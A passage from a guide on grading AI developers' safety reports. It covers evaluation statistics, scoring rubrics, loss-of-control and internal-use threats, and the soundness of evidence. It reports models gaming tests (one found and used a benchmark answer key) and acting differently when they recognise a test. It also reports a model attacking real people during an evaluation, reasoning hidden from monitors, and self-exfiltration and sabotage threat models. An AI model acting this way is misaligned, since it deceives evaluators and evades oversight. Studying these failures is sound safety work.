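Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. STREAM's grades have an order, so a weighted version that treats a half-point gap as half as serious as a full-point gap makes sense. Weighted kappa would be 0.76 if all 20 disagreements in the first example were half-point gaps, and 0.51 if they were all between satisfied and not satisfied. Unweighted kappa is 0.68 in both cases.

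Readers should choose a weighting before they compare grades, because the choice can change how closely they appear to agree. *Beyond Training* (2026) had two people rate the feasibility of seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with half-point weighting, and 0.74 with a scheme that penalises large gaps more heavily. With only seven items, changing one rating moved the 0.74 figure by about 0.13. The paper therefore reports the raw counts alongside kappa, which is good practice for anyone scoring a single report.

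Assessors need to calculate agreement from the independent grades before the adjudication meeting, which leaves only one set. They should also be wary of treating 80 grades from one report as 80 separate pieces of evidence, because a reader who misunderstands the elicitation criterion will make the same mistake on every test.

Reed and colleagues report no agreement figure, although they warn that "reasonable observers could disagree" with some of their grades. So there is no published evidence on how consistently two people apply STREAM. Assessments with other rubrics give a rough idea of what to expect:

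- *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index that Wan and colleagues later updated, reports 85.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67 across 1,000 pairs of scores.
- Wan and colleagues report 89.4% raw agreement for the 2025 edition.
- In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers graded 20 models' release-time reports on seven topics. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle changing pairs of readers, was 0.75.

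A widely used scale from 1977 counts anything above 0.61 as "substantial" agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that this scale, which came from behavioural science, has no special authority in AI evaluation. It proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scoring that decides compliance or feeds into regulatory reports. This minimum has no official standing, but the 0.67 and 0.75 above would both fall short of a similar threshold. STREAM may be harder to apply consistently than the index's single-point indicators, because one STREAM grade can depend on half a dozen details. A regulator that wants to attach consequences to grades should first run a trial, find the criteria on which its readers disagree most, and write clearer rules for those.

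### Scoring by language model

Human scoring is slow, and there are many reports. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total.

Their framework divides 100 points among eight sections. Safety evaluation gets 25 points, critical risk 20, and model details and training data 15 each. The remaining 25 cover intended use, inputs and outputs, hardware and energy use, and risk mitigation. Each section is divided into weighted subsections. For example, deception is worth four points and the model's release date half a point. The text describes 23 subsections but the table lists 36, so anyone reproducing the scores would first have to ask which list the software used.

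For each subsection, the software writes search queries and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models separately label the documentation as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority label. It then adds up the weighted scores. Mamirov and colleagues don't explain how many points a "mentioned" label is worth, or what happens if the three models choose three different labels.

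This measures something much broader than STREAM does. One label, worth five points, covers all of a company's reporting on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, so a company could disclose nothing about these risks and still score 95. Companies also get credit for information published anywhere, not just in the model report.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each score about 80% in the Atlas. Human scorers have given much lower marks. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100 and put Anthropic in a middle group that averaged 36. Some of the gap arises because the two projects count different things. Wan and colleagues devote 34 of their 100 indicators to the resources behind a model, such as training data and computing power, and xAI and Anthropic each scored at most three points there. They also scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documentation for the later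 Grok 4.1. But the Future of Life Institute's experts did consider the Grok 4.1 report. They gave xAI a D- for risk assessment, and one of them complained of "gaping holes". That grade covers the testing as well as the disclosure, so it doesn't prove the Atlas wrong either. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between their software's labels and human ones, so readers can't tell how much of the 80% is error.

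Other studies give reasons for caution. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a language model scored AI safety policy documents on a five-point scale, and its scores differed from human scores by one to two points on average, although the human scorers largely agreed with one another. Wan and colleagues found that their AI agent was good at gathering facts scattered across many web pages but worse on topics that required reading a few documents closely, which is most of the work in scoring a model report. It also sometimes returned passages that only looked relevant. The agent ran on Claude 4, released in May 2025. Current models are much stronger and may well do better, but an assessor would need to test them on the actual task.

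To test a scoring tool, the assessor needs a set of reports that two people have scored independently and a group has adjudicated. One person's scores are too unreliable to serve as the answer key. In *MetaGAI* (2026), two doctoral students rated the quality of 100 model and data cards, and their scores correlated at only 0.44, despite detailed rubrics and calibration examples. The assessor should set aside some of the adjudicated reports while adjusting the tool's instructions, so that the final test uses reports the tool was not tuned on. If the tool then agrees with each human reader about as well as the readers agree with each other, it is doing as well as another reader would on those reports.

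An overall agreement figure can hide a bias. Suppose the humans gave some credit for 30 of 80 criteria and none for the other 50. The tool wrongly gives credit for 10 of the 50 and wrongly denies it for 2 of the 30. It agrees with the humans on 85% of the criteria, but it credits the company with 38 instead of 30. Assessors should therefore count undeserved credit and undeserved zeros separately for each criterion.

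A few simpler checks would catch other faults. If the tool has to quote a passage for every point, ordinary software can confirm that the passage exists in the report. The assessor can also delete one detail from a report, such as the number of attempts per question, and check that only the relevant grade falls. Running the tool several times on the same report shows whether its grades are stable. The assessor should repeat the validation whenever the underlying model changes, and shouldn't rely on a company's own model to grade that company's report.

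Until a tool has passed such tests, using it to search is safer than using it to grade. Wan and colleagues combined searches by people and an agent. On average, the agent found information the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. People still had to decide which of the agent's finds were relevant. In a STREAM assessment, the tool could search for evidence after both readers have submitted their grades, focusing on the criteria where they found nothing.

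## Checking the parts of a report that STREAM does not cover

No published rubric for hacking, loss of control, internal use, human trials or safeguards is as ready to use as STREAM is for chemical and biological benchmarks. Assessors have to build criteria from guidance written for other purposes, often to advise testers on how to run a test. Most of the work is turning that advice into questions that a reader can answer from the report.

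### Cyberattack tests

McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be "relatively straightforward", and much of the standard carries over. A report on a hacking test should still specify the attacker, the number of tasks and the model version. But in many hacking tests the model works as an agent, running commands over many steps inside an isolated computer environment. This creates problems that a virology quiz doesn't have, such as the model finding the answer online or disabling the check that would have caught a failed attempt.

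The most useful source of extra criteria is *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It is written for third-party evaluators who run automated tests, in which software or a language model grades the answers. *Best Practice* advises them to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and 20–30% for the final run.

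The network also asks evaluators to document how they combined repeated attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A company could honestly report either figure, and a reader who didn't know the number of attempts would badly misjudge the model. An assessor could turn these points into a criterion in STREAM's format:

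A report meets the minimum standard for describing the test conditions for agents if it gives the number of attempts per task, how the company combined them, and the limit on time or tokens. To earn full credit, it must also state whether the model had internet access, whether anyone searched the transcripts for cheating, and whether the company tuned its prompts on the scored tasks.

Assessors set such criteria themselves and should publish them before scoring anything. The network was advising people who run tests, so much of what it wants them to keep, such as full logs and the exact version of the code, belongs in a tester's files and not in a public report. It also left agent tests and the interpretation of results outside its scope. It says many of its practices still apply to agents, and refers evaluators to other documents for the rest, including an example protocol from METR.

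When a chapter has no specific guidance, assessors can fall back on *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 blog post from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM has no criterion for conflicts of interest. The other four items work as a quick first check, but they are too broad to grade consistently, because a company could outline its method in one sentence or ten pages.

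*Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 paper on reporting test results, helps with public benchmarks. It draws on a review of 52 papers to propose a reporting framework, and it presents software that applies part of that framework to about 102,000 published results. The software flags missing settings, measures how complete the documentation is, records whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and compares scores from different sources. *Evaluation Cards* reports that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, and that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party.

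An assessor can use the tool to see whether anyone else got the score a company claims. The completeness figure is less suitable as a grade, because the researchers deliberately don't require every field in their framework. If a company runs a private hacking test and publishes little about it, the tool has almost no data to use.

### Loss of control and internal use

A company's staff can use its strongest models well before the public can. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to what a company should report about the risks of such use, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

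It is also the best available list for loss of control, because one of the two threats it covers is a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative, such as sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. The other is an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each threat, the company should provide evidence about means, motive and opportunity:

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
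|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on its own | Scores on research and coding tests; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored; past cheating on tasks | Permissions; how well monitoring works; results of attempts to defeat it |
| An insider misuses the model | How much more help it gives than public models | Staff vetting; security violations | Number of people at each level of access; logging |

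Some items would make good criteria with little change. If a company uses one AI model to monitor another, Delaney and colleagues want it to report what fraction of known bad actions the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. A reader can easily tell whether a report includes both numbers. Other items are too loose, such as the guide's question about what fraction of software tasks the model can solve in the company's own codebase. Delaney and colleagues concede that it is hard to decide how to count tasks and how much human review is too much.

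A total score would mislead, because Delaney and colleagues don't expect every report to include every item. They want the depth of a report to match the increase in risk since the last report, but they expect a company to explain any omission. An assessor could therefore grade each item as reported, omitted with a reason, or omitted without one. METR, for example, explained in its assessment of GPT-5 that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited abilities as an agent.

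An outsider should leave most of the insider row blank instead of marking it as missing. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies send this material to regulators in a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could learn from it.

Outsiders can check only some of the guide's deadlines. Under the guide, a company should report every three months, which anyone who receives the reports can verify. It should also send an update within 14 days if its case for safety no longer holds, but an outsider will rarely know when the 14 days began. Many of the items in the guide come from risk reports that Anthropic and others already publish, so it is feasible for companies to report them. The guide deliberately goes beyond the legal minimum, so a missing item isn't necessarily a breach of the law.

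### Human trials

In STREAM's ungraded advice on human uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues point out that the field has no standard of its own yet and suggest borrowing from medicine. CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, SPIRIT is the equivalent for trial plans, and public registries record the plan before the trial begins. An assessor could already score a company's trial against CONSORT, but the checklist is designed for a fixed treatment such as a drug, and a company may update its model halfway through a trial.

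The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cover this and other problems specific to AI, such as people in the control group secretly using a model. The paper offers them for assessing existing studies as well as designing new ones, which makes them the nearest equivalent to STREAM for human trials.

Unlike STREAM, they also cover the quality of the study. For a new causal claim, they set a significance threshold of 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. A trial with a p-value of 0.02 would fail, however openly the company reported it. An assessor checking only for completeness should instead ask whether the report gives the size of the effect, a confidence interval and the threshold the company chose in advance.

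The strict threshold guards against false claims that a model helps people, but it could backfire in a safety report. If a company wants to show that its model doesn't help people make weapons, a stricter threshold makes the reassuring result easier to get. The confidence interval matters more here, because a trial can find no significant effect even when its data are compatible with a large one.

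### Safeguards and outside testing

Safeguard tests have the least reporting guidance. The International Network's document excludes red teaming and recommends only that evaluators record whether safeguards were on and why, along with the methods and effects of any attempts to bypass them. An assessor can at least ask who attacked the safeguards, what access they had, how long they spent, what counted as a success and how often they succeeded.

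If outsiders did the testing, an assessor can use the rubric in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also covers whether the report justifies its methods and states its assumptions and limitations. The assessor gives each of these nine components 0, 1 or 2 points.

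Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. The reports averaged 0.86 points per component overall, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how testers were chosen and paid. These gaps make safeguard tests hard to interpret. A red team's failure to break a filter is much weaker evidence that the filter works if the team tried for an afternoon rather than a month, and readers of most of these reports would have struggled to tell how long the team had tried.

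The rubric is ready to use, but it measures only disclosure. A report gets full marks for review even if nobody reviewed the work, as long as it discloses this and explains why. For technical details, Staufer and colleagues refer readers to standards for specific kinds of test, but red teaming has no such standard.

### Justified and evasive omissions

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers:

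- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the expertise of any human participants, the main results, the study's limitations, and an example task with hazardous details removed.
- **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies and other developers: detailed methods, full threat models, and the techniques used to enhance the model's performance.
- **Private:** specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets, which go only to those who need them to deal with the risk.

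An assessor can use the tiers to judge a company's reasons for withholding information. The industry's own body puts a sample question in the public tier, yet none of the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues scored included one. A company that leaves it out needs a better reason than general concern about security.

The Forum placed elicitation techniques in the middle tier, but noted that many experts wanted them public and that a company could safely publish general principles or the number of hours it spent on them. A company that discloses nothing about elicitation is therefore withholding more than the Forum advises.

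How much a company should keep secret also depends on the result. Some experts told the Forum that a company should disclose more when it claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because the details are less hazardous and outsiders need them to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company has more reason to publish little beyond the risk level. An assessor should therefore worry most about an unexplained gap in the description of the method when the report concludes that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

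The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that a company withholding sensitive data can instead describe how it made and validated the dataset, and provide some metadata and perhaps synthetic examples. Suppose a report on a hacking test leaves out the tasks, the prompts that got past the safeguards, and the number of attempts per task. Publishing the tasks could let them leak into the training data of later models, so withholding them is reasonable if the company describes how it made them. Withholding the prompts is also reasonable because they would help attackers. The number of attempts would help only the reader, so leaving it out is either an oversight or an evasion. The assessor can ask for it, and a refusal without a specific reason suggests evasion.

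### Checking a report against the company's own safety framework

A report can satisfy every outside standard and still show that the company broke its own rules. To check for this, an assessor saves the version of the company's safety framework in force at release and lists every commitment for which the report should contain evidence. The assessor then marks each commitment as kept, broken, undisclosed or untestable. A commitment is undisclosed if the report omits the facts needed to judge whether the company kept it, and untestable if it is too vague for any facts to settle that.

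Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found a lot of untestable language in the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. The researchers, from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, sets limits, stays within them, and assigns responsibility. They gave each criterion one of seven scores from 0% to 100%, with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed everything.

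The median was 18%. Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere bottom with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These were the main weaknesses:

- **Vague thresholds.** Most frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds.
- **No measurable targets for safeguards.** No company scored above 10% for these.
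- **Little on loss of control.** The median score for measures against it was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
- **Discretionary wording.** Many companies wrote that they "may" take an important step, such as pausing development, and left unclear who decides.

Vagueness of this kind makes the model report uncheckable too. Suppose a report states that attackers got past the safeguards in 3% of attempts. A reader could tell that the company had broken a promise in its framework to keep the rate below 1%, but not whether it had kept a promise of "robust" safeguards, even though the report fully disclosed the result. By contrast, Naver's framework requires an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, so a report that gives its test dates would let a reader check whether the company kept to the three-month limit.

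An assessor should also compare versions of a company's framework, because the company can remove a commitment that has become inconvenient. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, released in August 2025, left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its commitment to share evaluation results.

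Their scores have limits. They cover what companies wrote, not what the companies did, and a company could score well with a clear threshold that is far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score of 34% is for a version the company replaced in February 2026, so an assessor should apply the published criteria to the current text instead of quoting that score.

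### Which standard to use for each part

| Part of the report | Best available standard | Can an assessor score with it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological benchmarks | STREAM | Yes | Covers reporting, not the quality of the tests |
| Cyberattack tests | STREAM, with additions from the International Network | After writing new criteria | No agreed criteria for agent tests |
| Public benchmark scores | *Evaluation Cards* | Partly, using its software | Little help with private tests |
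| Loss of control | Delaney and colleagues | Item by item, without a total | Some items lack clear definitions |
| Internal use: insider threats | Delaney and colleagues | Only with the confidential annex | Outsiders can't see most of the evidence |
| Human trials | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*; CONSORT | Yes, after separating disclosure from quality | CONSORT assumes a treatment that doesn't change |
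| Safeguards | A few recommendations from the International Network | Only with the assessor's own criteria | No reporting standard for red teaming |
| Testing by outsiders | Staufer and colleagues | Yes | Leaves technical details to other standards |
| Withheld details | Frontier Model Forum; Canadian AI Safety Institute | No, but they help to test a company's reasons | The Forum's tiers cover only biology |
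| Compliance with the safety framework | The framework itself; criteria from Stelling and colleagues | One commitment at a time | Vague commitments are untestable |

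## Judging whether the reported evidence supports the conclusion

An expert can largely judge a company's evidence from the published text alone. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading AI safety tests the way scientists read papers in a journal club, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims those measurements support.

An assessor can start by writing down the company's conclusion as one specific sentence, such as "this model can't give a novice meaningful help in producing a known virus", and listing the results it depends on. Companies often leave this unclear. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of Claude 4's biological tests but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on.

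### Relevance and sample size

Private tests are the hardest to judge. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave results for a private set of 33 bioweapons knowledge questions from the consultancy Deloitte. It said the test covered biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but gave no sample question. As Reed and colleagues point out, readers therefore couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, or whether a good answer was a rough summary or a detailed technical one.

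A high score on questions about textbook facts is weak evidence of danger, because an attacker could look the facts up, but the same score on questions that require detailed planning is alarming.

The test is also small, with only 33 questions. Suppose a model scored 60%, or about 20 correct answers. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions, so here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/33), or about 0.085. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 17 percentage points, so the model's true score on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. Run-to-run variation that affects many answers at once, such as a change of prompt or a tool that stops working, would add to this uncertainty.

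If the company's threshold were 70%, this result wouldn't show that the model was below it. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 370 questions. Running the same 33 questions ten times would make the score steadier but wouldn't make the questions more representative.

An assessor can do similar arithmetic for any test whose size the company discloses. This is especially useful for hacking tests, which may have only a handful of tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved none of the four network challenges that Anthropic used as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. A model that could solve half of all such challenges would still fail all four about 6% of the time, so an assessor can't use a score of zero to rule out even that level of ability with 95% confidence.

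### Thresholds and comparisons

A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can pick one that supports the conclusion it wants. For full credit on criterion 1.ii, McCaslin and colleagues require the company to state whether it set the threshold before seeing the score. Readers can't verify the answer, but they can check the company's earlier reports for signs that the rules have changed. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, Anthropic called its LAB-Bench test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic didn't repeat this for Claude 4 and stated only that the models were below the threshold.

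Some thresholds are stated without a number. OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities partly because they couldn't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking puzzles. Its Deep Research model solved 70% of them, and Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed what score would count as sufficient.

Without a threshold, readers need a good comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether any of them was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. A score below expert level is a natural reason to rule out a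 risk, but the model did not score clearly below the experts on any of the six tests. Google DeepMind therefore needed another argument for its conclusion that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

The added baseline also has a flaw, which Reed and colleagues disclose in a note to their chart. The experts took the harder version of the virology test, where they had to pick every correct answer, while Gemini took the version with a single correct answer. On a question with five options, a guesser has a 20% chance of picking the one right answer but only about a 3% chance of picking the right combination. The experts would probably have scored higher on Gemini's version, so the chart makes Gemini look stronger against them than it should. Assessors who bring in outside scores should check that the people and the model took the same version of the test.

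The easier format can also hide progress from one model to the next. That may be why o3 and o1 tied at 59% on it, although o3 led by 44% to 35% on the harder version. The easier version may have reached its ceiling at 59%. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which several biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, probably in part because of errors in the questions or answers.

The format may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder version, which came out after the o3 report. But it could have warned readers about the effect of the format, as it did when it changed another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. An assessor with only the o3 report could have seen that a newer, generally stronger model had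 tied with its predecessor on a single-answer test, and treated the tie as inconclusive.

### Elicitation

Readers can rarely see how hard a company tried to get a high score, but they can look for the number of attempts and the tools the model had, and check whether anyone else has got a better result from the same model.

Allowing more attempts per task can greatly raise a score. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

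Outside results can be just as useful for checking a company's scores. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman replied that the company should have explained why. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%.

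Stein-Perlman, who collected these cases, admits that he cherry-picked them, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The cases show how large the error can be, but not how common it is. He also thinks Meta was right to conclude that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but the poor elicitation still invalidated Meta's argument for that conclusion.

### From results to conclusion

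OpenAI concluded in its o3 report that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It gave results from four biological tests. By its own account, the first was close to saturation, and on the other three the model matched or beat human experts. Stein-Perlman argued that these results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't explained why it thought otherwise. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since all four tests covered knowledge and troubleshooting, and a novice might still fail for lack of practical laboratory skill. But it needed to state its reason so that readers could assess it.

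He had similar complaints about the other companies' reports. Google DeepMind didn't explain whether it thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker than a human expert or safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. He criticized Google DeepMind's hacking tests less, because the scores were low enough to suggest that the model was safe, although the company hadn't published its thresholds.

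None of the three companies appears to have published a reply, but that doesn't prove him right. He accepts that some of the practices he criticises may be more defensible than the published summaries suggest.

The writer nostalgebraist objected more generally that a deceptive, misaligned model might have produced the same results reported in the Claude 4 system card. Although nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, very little of that doubt came from evidence in the card.

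Passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would probably pass too. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If 95% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones would pass the company's tests, a pass lowers that chance only to 19%. If only 10% of dangerous models would pass, it lowers the chance to below 3%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but an assessor can ask how likely a dangerous model would have been to produce each reassuring result.

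### Tests that are too easy

Once models pass an easy test, it can no longer show that they lack a capability. This is increasingly a problem for readers of 2026 reports. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observed in September, in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, that scores on several familiar benchmarks were bunching near the top, which made small differences between models hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on SecureBio's virology test, almost three times the expert baseline, so no company could use that result to argue that the model knows less than an expert.

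The company then has to base its case on other evidence. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied partly on weaknesses that the model shared with Mythos 5.1, which it had also judged below CB-2. This kind of argument is reasonable because one missing skill can stop a project, however strong the others are.

An assessor should ask whether each weakness in the model would remain with better prompts and tools, and whether a person working with the model could make up for it. They should also look for evidence that the weakness would matter to a real attacker. If an argument relies on an assessment of an earlier model, any mistakes in that assessment carry over.

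### Models that recognise tests

People who read about a test usually want to know how the model will behave outside it. The results are weaker evidence of that if the model can tell when it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Recognising a test can make a model look more capable, as it did here, or safer if the test measures behaviour.

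Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 stated that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so the gap between them is only suggestive. But a company that counts only the cases where its model mentions a test in writing will probably miss some.

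Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the company claims that the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. They also prove that a score averaged across both settings can't reveal the differential. A model that behaves well in every test and badly in all ordinary use can have the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

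This problem weakens some conclusions more than others. If a model carried out an attack in a test, it can carry out that attack under those conditions, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A claim that a model *rarely* deceives people is much less secure, because the model may hold back that behaviour when it recognises a test. For such claims, an assessor should look for an experiment that varies how much the situation seems like a test. In one such experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning.

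Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an automated search for signs, inside the model, that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice. The search found them in 43% of the transcripts from the company's behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with a serious effort to measure this and with admitting that it lowers confidence in the model's safety. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to discount the reassuring results. The criticism is fair, because 43% is the share of transcripts affected, and the effect in each could be trivial or large. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to cheema's November post.

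Companies shouldn't dismiss bad results on the grounds that the model thought it was being tested, either. During a hacking evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

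### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Companies often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating or deliberately underperforming. This check works less well if the model can do the relevant thinking without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

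The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported some of AISI's figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models keep content out of their reasoning without being told to.

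If a company reports reading the transcripts and finding no sign of deliberate underperformance, this is useful evidence but weaker than it would have been a year ago. The evidence is probably strongest for long, difficult tasks that the model can't yet do without writing out its reasoning. An assessor should give the claim more weight if the company also has evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own words, such as similar scores from a version fine-tuned to do its best on the test.

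### Whether assessors should judge soundness

STREAM covers what a model report discloses, but not whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues say they limited version 1 largely to keep it easy to use and because they lacked time, but their paper also gives better reasons for not judging soundness. Experts have little consensus on how to interpret test results or use them in decisions. The developer is often best placed to interpret them because it has full knowledge of the model and the testing process. An outsider who calls the evidence inadequate may not have seen all of it.

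A regulator also has reason to be cautious about declaring the evidence sound, because the company can present its staff's opinion as an official finding that the model is safe. Grading only disclosure avoids this and leaves the scientific argument to a wider range of specialists.

Most readers won't notice that a test is bad if the company describes it well. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the tobacco industry supported its safety claims for decades with research that used flawed methods. Anthropic accepts in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, counts a company's claim that it tested enough to justify a release as a safety claim in its own right. On that view, outsiders should be able to examine both the scores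 and whether the testing was sufficient.

The case for judging soundness is stronger, provided the assessor keeps that judgment separate from the disclosure grades. People act on a company's conclusion, yet the invented company in the worked example earned 11 out of 20 points for a report whose results contradicted its conclusion. The assessor can publish the grades as a grid and add a signed opinion that labels each conclusion "supported", "not supported" or "impossible to judge from the text". A numerical score for soundness would suggest more agreement among experts than exists.

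Some of these judgments are easy to defend. A 33-question test can't reliably distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 70%, and a company can't cite a model's weakness relative to experts if the model beat them. Others are disputed, such as whether a model's skill at answering questions about virology experiments would help a novice in the lab. In disputed cases, the assessor should set out the disagreement and explain which view they find more convincing. They should also make clear that a finding of "not supported" doesn't mean the model is dangerous, since a company can reach the right conclusion from poor evidence, as Meta apparently did.

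## Verifying a report with access to non-public evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote about a staff survey: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." A reader could question whether a survey was good evidence, but couldn't tell whether the sentence was accurate. It was inaccurate because one of the 16 participants never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

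METR found this out because Anthropic gave it unpublished material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of work auditing. An auditor uses deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety claims, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards.

### Following one claim through an audit

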